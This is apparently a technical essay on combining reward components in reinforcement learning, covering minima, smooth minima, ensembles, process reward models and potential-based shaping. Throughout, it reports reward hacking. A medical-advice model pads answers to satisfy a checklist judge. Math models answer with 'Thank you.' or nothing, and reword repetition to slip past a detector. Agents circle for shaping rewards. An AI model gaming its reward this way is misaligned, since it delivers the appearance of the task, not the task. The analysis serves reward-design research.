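*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a minimum. A language model judged medical advice against a checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward raised its score on checklists of the same kind (coverage) from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians (appropriateness), such as whether advice to seek emergency care is clear or buried in text, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For a case of a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

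The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then tried a version in which the judge read the original criteria in a few groups, and a group counted only if all its criteria held. For yes-or-no criteria, this is the same as taking the minimum or the product within each group. Their own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

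| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups in the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

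Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Strictness doesn't seem to explain the gain, because partial credit and a single overall mark did about as well as all-or-nothing groups. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. The result therefore supports judging the criteria together more than taking the minimum. The judge also gave the joint verdict directly, so no program took the minimum of separate scores.

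The benefit depends on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. In writing, training on the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so sums aren't always harmful. In medicine, no version in the table came near the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a model can raise its reward by adding material. After training with ProRubric, answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

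All-or-nothing groups also give a weaker signal to a model that is far from meeting them. If the criteria hold independently, making one more likely raises the expected reward at a rate equal to the group's weight times the probability that all the others hold. With three other criteria at 0.5 each, that probability is 0.125, and with three at 0.9 it is 0.73. When a single group contained the whole checklist, all the responses to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, which gives no signal to training that compares responses within a set.

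### The minimum as a probability

Suppose every score is the correct probability that its criterion holds, which requires each classifier to meet the conditions for calibration and more. The minimum is then an upper bound on the probability that all the criteria hold, since they can't all hold more often than the least likely one does. A lower bound comes from the failures. The probability that at least one criterion fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. Together these are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

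max(0, D₁ + … + Dₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(D₁, …, Dₙ)

Suppose three criteria each score 0.9 at 100 moments, and each fails at 10 of them. All three hold at 90 moments if the failures coincide, but at only 70 if no two criteria fail at the same moment. The joint probability is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, and it is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the criteria are independent. The scores alone don't determine which case applies. With ten scores of 0.9, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and it is about 0.35 if the criteria are independent. The minimum therefore constrains the joint probability less as the number of criteria grows.

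The minimum equals the probability that all the criteria hold when they are nested, meaning that any outcome that meets a stricter criterion also meets the looser ones. Suppose the criteria are that the book lies within 10, 5 and 1 centimetres of its place, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. All three hold whenever the strictest does, so the joint probability is 0.4. But the strictest classifier alone would have given the same reward.

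When the criteria are not nested, the minimum can rank two behaviours in the wrong order. If one behaviour meets each of three independent criteria with probability 0.9, and another meets them with probabilities 0.8, 1 and 1, the first has the higher minimum (0.9 versus 0.8), but the second is more likely to meet all three (0.8 versus 0.729). The product of the probabilities ranks these two correctly because the criteria are independent, but it underestimates the probability of meeting them all when criteria tend to fail together.

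### Which component the agent learns from

When the reward is the minimum of several scores, it changes only when the lowest score changes. If the scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the reward is 0.3, and it stays there if the second score rises to 0.9 or the third falls to 0.4. Raising the first score raises the reward by the same amount up to 0.6, where the second score begins to limit it. So the agent works on one criterion at a time, and the others can get worse without lowering the reward until one of them becomes the lowest.

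Taking the minimum is a problem if the lowest score can't rise. Suppose one classifier checks whether a latch has closed, which the camera cannot show, and always outputs 0.05. A behaviour with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 then gets the same reward as one with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05. If the scores are summed instead, the latch score adds 0.05 to both, and the better behaviour gets 1.2 more. If the latch score instead varies randomly between 0.04 and 0.05, normalising rewards within a group amplifies that noise.

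Verma similarly warns that if correctness is close to zero in almost every attempt, the gate blocks all the other components, and the agent can't learn from them. Verma suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

A useful component can dominate the minimum just because its scores are on a lower scale. Suppose one behaviour scores 0.6 and 0.5 on two classifiers, and another scores 0.8 and 0.45. The first has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0.45. If the first classifier's scores are halved, the behaviours score 0.3 and 0.5 against 0.4 and 0.45, and the second has the higher minimum, 0.4 to 0.3. The product favours the second behaviour both times, since halving one component halves every product. Applying the same increasing function, such as the logit, to all the components doesn't change which behaviour has the higher minimum. But classifiers that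 were trained with different base rates, or that are overconfident to different degrees, are effectively on different scales.

Training also maximises the average of the minimum scores, which differs from the minimum of the average scores. Suppose that on each attempt a robot can either tidy one of two rooms perfectly, scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1), or tidy both badly, scoring (0.4, 0.4). If it alternates between the rooms, each room averages 0.5, but the minimum is 0 on every attempt. With the minimum as its reward, the robot will tidy both rooms badly, even though alternating would leave each room cleaner on average.

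The average of the minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, and the two are equal only if the same component is always among the lowest. A designer who wants the minimum of the averages cannot get it by choosing a reward for individual attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues note that objectives of this kind are typically hard to optimise, because samples do not give unbiased estimates of their gradient. The weights in Yuan and colleagues' method are a partial substitute, since they depend on each component's average over many answers.

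### Errors in the components

Random errors lower the minimum on average, even if each score is correct on average, because the lowest score is often the one with the most negative error. If the true scores are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the minimum is too low by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three scores and 1.54 with ten. For example, if the true scores are all 0.7 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the minimum averages 0.658 with three scores and 0.623 with ten.

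Errors barely lower the average minimum when one component is far below the rest, because they rarely change which one is lowest. With the same errors, true scores of 0.67, 0.95 and 0.95 give an average minimum of 0.67, while three true scores of 0.7 give 0.658, even though their true minimum is higher. Noise therefore puts balanced behaviour at a small disadvantage, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted from a minimum.

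Taking the minimum can hide a falsely high score. Suppose a robot has put the book in its place and let go of it, scoring 0.9 on each, but has knocked over the other books. The third score, for leaving the other books standing, should be 0.1, but the classifier outputs 0.95. The minimum is then 0.9, the same as if the robot had knocked nothing over. The error raises the minimum by 0.8 and would raise a sum by 0.85, so the minimum gives little more protection against it than a sum.

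The minimum can direct the agent towards such errors. While the third score is the lowest, the agent can increase the reward only by raising that score, and getting a wrongly high score from the third classifier may be easier than leaving the other books standing. The minimum prevents an agent from compensating for a failure that the classifiers detect, but it does not protect a property that only one faulty score measures.

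A second classifier for the same property can reduce the share of failures missed. If each classifier misses 5% of failures, independently of the other, 0.25% get past both. If they were trained on the same photographs and miss the same failures, the figure stays at 5%.

### Penalising low scores before adding them

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) still add the scores but transform one of them first. They borrow the idea from economics that a person with almost no bread gains much more from another loaf than a person with plenty. Their reward combines ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the version they selected, they double a harmlessness rating r if it is negative and replace it with log(r + 1) if it is positive.

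Suppose one response has a helpfulness of 3 and a harmlessness of −2, and another has 0.5 on both. Each has a plain sum of 1. After the transformation, the first gets 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91. But if the first had a helpfulness of 6, it would get 2 and score higher than the second, so enough helpfulness can still outweigh the harm.

In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, another language model judged which responses were more harmless. The version trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons that were not ties. It won 52% on helpfulness, so the gain in harmlessness did not appear to make it less helpful. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the doubling of negative ratings, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often avoided answering. A stronger penalty for low scores can therefore improve on a plain sum, but the experiments did not test taking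 the minimum.

The economic formula behind the transformation connects the sum, the product and the minimum. It replaces each positive score D with D¹⁻ᵃ/(1 − a), or with log D when a = 1, and adds the results. At a = 0 this is the plain sum. At a = 1 it ranks behaviours in the same order as the product, and as a grows, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 beat three scores of 0.6 under both the sum and the product. The three scores of 0.6 win only once a passes a value between 6 and 7, so the minimum penalises low scores much more strongly than the product does.

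### The smooth minimum

A smooth minimum lies close to the lowest component but still responds to the others. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, use one to train a controller for a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller has to raise the plasma's current and density and give it a target shape without overloading the magnets' coils. Each component starts from an error d and a tolerance g rather than a classifier's output, and is computed as

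rₖ = 1/(1 + (d/g)²)

An error equal to the tolerance gives 0.5, and a third of the tolerance gives 0.9. The reward is a weighted average of the components:

R = Σ wₖrₖ, with wₖ = exp(−5rₖ)/Σ exp(−5rⱼ)

For components of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the lowest has a weight of 0.965 and R is 0.128. Components of 0.8 and 0.7 have weights of 0.38 and 0.62, so R is 0.738, closer to their average than to the minimum. Adding more high components raises R. With ten at 0.9 and one at 0.1, R is 0.22, because the ten small weights add up.

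Adishchev and colleagues chose this reward because a weighted sum lets the controller trade one objective for another. They write that the smooth minimum pays only for improving whichever objective is currently worst. The formula is less benign than that. The slope of R with respect to one component is

wₖ(1 − 5(rₖ − R))

which is negative for any component more than 0.2 above R. Improving such a component reduces the reward, and neglecting it can increase the reward. If one of the two components at 0.9 drops to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.9 and 0.1, R rises from 0.128 to 0.160. The drop gives that component more weight in the average, and 0.5 is still well above R.

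Hahami and colleagues' formula for a cautious reward avoids this side effect. With β = 1/5 and the components in place of the possible rewards, it becomes

R = −(1/5) log(average of exp(−5rₖ))

Its slope in each component is the weight wₖ, which is always positive. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.31, which is further from the true minimum of 0.1, but the same drop from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers it to 0.29.

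The tolerances also determine which component is lowest. A current error of 10 kiloamperes gives a component of 0.5 if the tolerance is 10 and 0.9 if it is 30. Choosing the tolerances therefore sets priorities among the components, much like choosing the weights in a sum.

The controller's reward also adds a bonus to the smooth minimum. The plasma starts against the machine's inner wall, and the controller has to detach it into a "diverted" shape. Once it has done so, it receives an extra 1 at every step. Since R never exceeds 1, even a badly controlled diverted plasma receives at least as much reward as a perfectly controlled one at the wall. Adishchev and colleagues intended this bonus to make short deviations from the other targets worthwhile. Around the transition, almost every version of the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets required. The researchers suspect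 that this makes the transition smoother and more stable, but the smooth minimum was supposed to discourage this kind of trade between objectives.

In 1,024 simulated tests, the controller formed the diverted shape in 86% of cases and kept it to the end in 58%. For the highest target currents, these figures were 59% and 28%. These results all come from one controller trained with this reward, so they show that an agent can learn from a smooth minimum, but not that it would have done worse with a sum.

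### A minimum over estimates of the same thing

So far, each score has measured a different criterion. Designers also take the minimum over an ensemble, which is a group of models trained to estimate the same quantity. The calculation is the same, but a low score means something different. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 can both be correct if one classifier estimates whether the book is in place and the other estimates whether the gripper has let go, but at least one score is wrong if both classifiers estimate whether the book is in place.

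Random errors pull the minimum down, which is the purpose of taking it over an ensemble but a side effect when the scores measure different criteria. With five models and normally distributed errors, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. In the earlier example with five success classifiers, taking the minimum would reduce the score of the familiar success from 0.9 to about 0.88 and that of the unfamiliar failure from 0.5 to about 0.15.

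Requiring unanimous approval for a reward rejects more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. Suppose eight judges each reject 10% of correct answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, independently. A wrong answer then has a 1 in 100 million chance of passing all eight, but a correct answer has only a 43% chance.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed optimising the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, early work on such ensembles found that they reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the idea to a method that trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Each member of its ensemble implies an estimate of the same true reward, and the final policy maximises the lowest estimate,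 minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the ensemble with the set of possible true rewards that have a given correlation with the reward the designer wrote down. The method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in that set. In both test environments, the resulting policy had the highest worst-case reward on average over a wide range of assumed correlations, and the smallest variation. These results support the method on the measure it optimises, a minimum over rewards for the policy as a whole, but they don't show what happens when an agent receives the lowest of several scores at every step.

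GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model on the actual minimum of several scores. But that minimum stayed at zero because their judges disagreed, so the experiment is an extreme case of the latch that the camera cannot show.

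## Taking the minimum over the steps of a trajectory

A designer can also take the minimum over time. If the steps of an episode score r₁ to rₙ, the episode is then worth as much as its worst step:

M = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Taking the minimum suits tasks in which one bad step spoils the result. A proof with one false step is invalid. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (Cui and Yu, 2023) gives the example of a route through a communication network, which can carry only as much data as its slowest link. With a sum, a trajectory that contains a bad step can score higher than one that doesn't, because many good steps make up for the bad one.

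The minimum is a poor choice when an agent can make up for an early mistake. If a solver writes that 7 × 8 is 54, then notices the mistake and reaches the right answer, the solution still gets the wrong step's score. The minimum is also useless with a success classifier that scores every state. If a robot has to put a book on a shelf, the book is not there when the episode starts, so the minimum is close to 0 whatever the robot does next. The last or highest score is suitable for reaching a goal like this, while the minimum is suitable for a condition that has to hold throughout, such as not knocking over the other books.

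Even for a proof, the minimum is only an upper bound on the probability that every step is correct, as it was for several criteria. The bound becomes looser as the proof gets longer.

### The recursion for a minimum

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value for each state, which is the return they expect from that state onwards. They don't need to wait for the end of an episode to update it, because the value of a sum obeys a simple recursion:

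value now = average of (reward now + γ × value of the next state)

Cui and Yu replace the addition with a minimum:

value now = average of min(reward now, γ × value of the next state)

They prove that repeated updates settle on a single answer if changing the later value never changes the result by a larger amount. The resulting policy is optimal if, in addition, raising the later value never lowers the result and the environment is deterministic. The minimum meets the first two conditions, and the environment is deterministic in board games and many routing problems.

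Cui and Yu keep the discount factor because it encourages the agent to postpone negative rewards. But when scores are between 0 and 1, discounting lowers the scores of later steps. At γ = 0.99, a score of 0.9 after 100 steps counts as 0.33, so the last step of a long episode would often determine the minimum. The examples below use γ = 1.

The recursion fails when outcomes are random because the average of a minimum is not the minimum of the averages. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes, each with two steps. On route A, the first step scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. On route B, both steps score 0.4.

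- The recursion first computes the value of A's second step, which is 0.5 on average, and then takes min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. It therefore prefers A to B.
- The actual minimum on A is 0.5 half of the time and 0.1 otherwise, which averages 0.3. B is better.

The fix is to include the lowest score so far in the state. When the robot reaches A's second step, its state then includes the 0.5 from the first step, and the value of that state is the average of min(0.5, 0.9) and min(0.5, 0.1), which is the correct 0.3.

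### Why the policy needs the lowest score too

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the best action itself depends on the past. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent has no influence on it. The agent then chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and −2 in the rest. These are the average minimums:

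| First reward | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The agent should take the risk after a good start, because playing safe would certainly lower the minimum to 0. It should play safe after a bad start, because the risk could only lower the minimum further. An agent that remembers the first reward gets −0.15 on average, while one that doesn't gets −0.5 by always playing safe or −0.2 by always taking the risk.

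Nägele and colleagues report −0.5 for Cui and Yu's recursion. That figure depends on their setting the value after the last step to 0, which makes any reward above 0 count as 0. If that value is instead infinity, so that it never affects the minimum, the recursion chooses the risky action and gets −0.2, which is still worse than the best policy.

Their own method turns the minimum back into a sum, so that a designer can use an unmodified standard algorithm. The program stores the lowest score so far, h, and after the first step it replaces each score r with min(0, r − h). Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 become rewards of 0.9, −0.3, 0 and −0.3, which add up to the minimum, 0.3. After the first step no reward is positive, so an agent that can end the episode early has a reason to do so.

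Nägele and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated spacecraft that had to land in wind without reaching a high speed at any point. They subtracted a penalty for the highest speed reached, which is equivalent to adding the minimum of the negated penalties. This gave a better balance between landing reward and top speed than penalizing the squared speed at every step, over a range of penalty strengths with five training runs each.

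Other objectives also require memory. Peng, Tian and Fain maximise a nonlinear function of several accumulated rewards, and their version of the recursion tracks the time and the rewards accumulated so far.

### A general recursion

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the sum and the minimum as two cases of one scheme. A designer specifies a starting value and a rule that combines each reward r with the result x for the later steps. For the sum, the starting value is 0 and the rule is r + γx. For the minimum, the starting value is infinity and the rule is min(r, γx). Some objectives need more than one number. To compute the mean, the program keeps a count and a total, and divides the total by the count at the end.

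How rewards are combined over a trajectory changes what agents do, even when the rewards stay the same. In a small grid world with different penalties along the way and a reward at the goal, an agent that maximised the highest reward ignored the penalties and took a short path, while one that maximised the lowest reward avoided risk. In a second environment, where wind pushed the agent about, maximising the lowest reward also produced more cautious and consistent paths.

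Tang and colleagues keep the state as it is. When transitions are random, they learn the whole distribution of the later result instead of its average. On route A, the program would take the minimum of 0.5 and each possible score, which gives 0.5 or 0.1, and then average these to get 0.3. This corrects the value of a given policy, but the policy still has no memory of earlier steps, so in Nägele and colleagues' example it could not do better than −0.2. Tang and colleagues discuss random transitions only briefly and leave a full investigation to future work.

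Much of this difficulty does not arise when a language model writes out its reasoning. The state is the question plus everything the model has written, which determines the lowest score so far, and the only randomness is in sampling the words.

### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model is a classifier that scores every step of a written solution, whereas a verifiable reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Process reward models had worked well for choosing among finished solutions, which researchers typically rank by their lowest step score. They had worked much less well in training, and DeepSeek listed them among the unsuccessful attempts in its R1 report. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the problem is summing the step scores during training, and that training should also use the minimum.

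They built their process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score and trained it as a binary classifier on PRM800K, a set of human judgements of whether individual steps are correct. They trained only the new layer at first, then the whole network. To test the reward model, they used it to choose among 1,024 solutions that another model had generated for each problem. The chosen solutions were right on 62.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. On a set of easier school problems, they were right 91.6% of the time.

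For training, they transform the score rᵢ of each step into

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T)/Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and leave the rest of the program unchanged, so it still adds up the rewards. The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to the lowest score. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its score and every other step gets 0. This is the same weighted average as the smooth minimum of the fusion controller, and it has the same flaw in principle: raising a step that is already well above the lowest can reduce the total. At the T = 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues use, the weights of such steps are so small that the effect hardly matters.

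The table shows the steps of one response to a geometry problem. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The first mistake is in step 5. The return of a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Cheng and colleagues use T = 1 for this illustration, and the last column applies their formula with the value of T used in training.

| Step | Score | Return, plain sum | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 |
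|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

If we ignore the comparison with other responses, the plain sum makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, even though the answer is wrong. The minimum makes every step less likely, as checking the final answer would. At T = 1, the first mistake gets the most blame, which Cheng and colleagues consider a benefit. At T = 0.1, this benefit disappears because the planning steps get as much blame as the mistake.

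Steps after the worst one get a return close to 0, so a later correction gets almost no credit. When scores are positive, this can also give a better step less credit than a worse one. Suppose the first step scores 0.6. If the second scores 0.5, it is the worst step and its return is 0.5. If it scores 0.9, it comes after the worst step and its return is 0. (At T = 0.1, the returns are 0.37 and 0.04.) Nägele and colleagues' differences would rank the two correctly, at −0.1 and 0. Mistakes in the example score below zero, where the formula works as intended, which may be why training succeeded anyway.

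### Results of training on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight responses to each problem in a batch. They compared three rewards: the process reward model's scores alone, a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and a mixture of the two in which only about 800 of the problems had a known answer. The table shows the average accuracy on five math tests, using the best saved version of each model.

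| Model | Before training | Step scores, minimum | Final answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers, although it never used a correct answer. Rewards that included step scores reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps as final answers alone. The advantage of combining the two is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where the combination reached 82.5% and final answers alone reached 60.0%. On the other four tests, the combination averaged 46.0% and final answers alone averaged 45.3%.

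When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not they added final answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they took the minimum instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

This is strong evidence against the plain sum, but weaker evidence for the minimum in particular. The sum also produces much larger returns, up to 2.54 in the example, so the updates differ in size as well as direction. Averaging over the steps would also have kept the returns small and removed the reward for extra steps, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it. They varied the temperature and reported 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. If these runs are comparable, moving closer to the true minimum by lowering T from 0.1 to 0.01 does not help. They may not be comparable, because all three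 are labelled as using the mixture, yet the results for T = 0.1 are identical on every test to those reported elsewhere in the paper for step scores alone.

### Planning without solving

The models trained on the sum learned to write plans without solving the problems. One model, asked to compute a trigonometric expression, listed seven steps, such as rewriting the terms with known identities and combining the results, but never put in a number. The steps of a plan score well because they contain little that can be wrong.

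Summing the classifier's scores over the steps rewards the model for adding harmless steps. Ten steps at 0.9 earn 9, and twenty earn 18. Taking the minimum gives 0.9 in both cases, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Taking the minimum still does not reward the model for solving the problem. If the response in the example had stopped after its three planning steps, its sum would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and its minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. The minimum therefore favours stopping much more than the sum does when the attempt would fail. The table supports Cheng and colleagues' explanation of how credit is divided within a response. But however the scores are combined, a classifier that scores only the steps it is given does not penalise a missing solution.

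### Short and empty answers

Each step is another chance of a low score. Suppose the classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a correct step a low score, independently of the other steps. A correct solution with three steps then has a 14% chance of a low minimum, and one with twenty steps has a 64% chance. A model trained on the minimum can reduce this risk by writing less, or by fitting the same amount of text into fewer steps.

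Cheng and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour. Their program starts a new step at each empty line, and in one version the model stopped writing empty lines, so the classifier scored the whole solution as one step. They trace this to how that version compared responses. It subtracted an average reward for every step, which penalised responses with more steps even when the totals were equal. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps solved the problem.

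The other behaviour appeared in every experiment that used the step scores alone. In the run the paper describes, around training step 270, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer mathematical problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows, so a polite sentence gets a high score as a harmless beginning.

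Cheng and colleagues call this inevitable with the current design of process reward models. Taking the minimum also seems to contribute. If "Thank you." scores 0.95 and a correct solution has nine steps that score 0.9 each, the minimum gives "Thank you." the higher reward, whereas the sum gives the solution 8.1. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, an answer with no steps would have a minimum of infinity. Taking the minimum delayed exploitation from training step 25 to step 270, but the model could still exploit the reward in a different way.

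In the main experiments, mixing in known final answers for a tenth of the problems closed this loophole, because an empty answer is never correct. A designer without known answers could treat the end of the response as one more step and train a classifier to score whether the problem has been solved. A minimum that included this score would be low for an empty answer or for a plan without a solution.

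Even the mixture failed in a run with doubled step rewards. At step 361, some responses that the answer check accepted were long and full of repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Taking the minimum doesn't reward repetition, but it doesn't penalise it if the repeated steps score well. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive responses a reward of 0, the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their detector missed.

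### Crediting steps without a minimum

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, take another approach to the same problem, for language models that act in several steps, such as searching a web shop and buying a product. They retrain the reward model alongside the policy and need no labels for individual steps. In each round, the program sorts whole episodes into better and worse ones by their outcome, and a second language model learns to make the better ones more likely. The reward for an action is

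β log(probability under the second model/probability under the previous policy)

where β sets the scale. An action that the second model has come to favour gets a positive reward.

The program compares this reward with those of the other steps in the group and adds a separate term for the outcome of the whole episode. It does not add up the rewards of later steps, so a model cannot raise an action's reward by adding harmless actions after it. A mistake that the agent later corrects is also penalized less than under a minimum, because the episode still counts as good and the correction can receive its own reward.

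Averaged over three runs, the share of successful purchases in the web shop rose from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5% with Liu and colleagues' method. In a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. The agents also needed fewer steps to succeed. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with taking a minimum, and their tasks provide an outcome score for every episode, while Cheng and colleagues' experiments with step scores alone used no outcome scores.

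## When an added classifier reward changes the best policy

A task reward that arrives only on success gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance, so designers often add a classifier's score to the task reward at every step. This can change which policy is best, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

Suppose a robot has to drive through a door. Getting through earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. In 80% of recorded attempts, a robot that reached the spot just outside the door went on to get through, so the classifier scores that spot 0.8. At γ = 0.99, a robot that drives through at once earns 10. One that stays outside forever earns 0.8 at each step, for a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80, so the best policy is now to wait outside.

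Waiting one step delays the reward of 10, which lowers the return by 0.1, but adds 0.8 from the classifier. Waiting therefore increases the return whenever the added reward exceeds 0.1 per step, and the designer could prevent this here by multiplying the score by less than 0.125. But this limit depends on the task. At γ = 0.999, a one-step delay lowers the return by only 0.01, so the factor has to be below 0.0125, which leaves a very weak signal.

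A time limit can hide the problem. If episodes last at most 100 steps, the robot gets its highest return, 54, by waiting for 99 steps and driving through on the last one. Every episode then counts as a success, and the only sign of the problem is that episodes last all 100 steps.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the agent rode in small circles and collected the reward without ever arriving. Each circle takes the bicycle closer to the goal for half of its length and farther away for the other half, so circling yields a net reward if the reward for getting closer exceeds any penalty for moving away. The paper also mentions a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.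 *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a racing game in which a boat earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. The boat drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the lap.

### Paying for changes in the score

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping reward that avoids these failures. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in potential:

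F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). The sum collapses like a telescope, and after N steps only the two ends are left:

total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

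The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. The first term vanishes in an episode that never ends, because γᴺ approaches zero. If the episode can end in several states, the agent's actions affect the first term, so the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, a condition Grzes added in 2017. The same cancellation works from any later state s, so the shaping reward lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action in each state stays the same.

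In the door example, let Φ be the classifier's score while the episode lasts and zero once it has ended. Each step of waiting outside now earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008, which adds up to −0.8 after discounting if the robot waits forever. Driving through earns 10 + 0 − 0.8 = 9.2. The difference is 10, the same as without the classifier. The robot still gets some guidance on the way. If a spot further back scores 0.3, moving from there to the door earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.492. Going back earns −0.503, so the robot loses reward overall by driving back and forth.

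The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. Suppose one exit gives a task reward of 1 and has a score of 0.2, while another gives 0.5 and has a score of 0.9. If the program uses the scores as final potentials, they add 0.198 and 0.891 to the task rewards, so the worse exit has the higher total, 1.39 compared with 1.20. If the final potentials are zero, the better exit has the higher total however wrong the scores are.

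Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using V\*, the best expected return obtainable from each state, as the potential. The sum of the task reward and the shaping reward then averages zero for the best action in any state and less than zero for every other action, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In their grid world, this potential helped the agent learn faster. V\* is unknown before training, but a classifier that predicts eventual success can approximate it. If the task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the classifier's output differs from V\* mainly because of discounting and because the policy that produced its training data may be worse than the best one.

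### Scores that change during training

A retrained discriminator changes its scores as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that depend on the time step t as well as on the state:

F = γΦ(next state, t + 1) − Φ(state, t)

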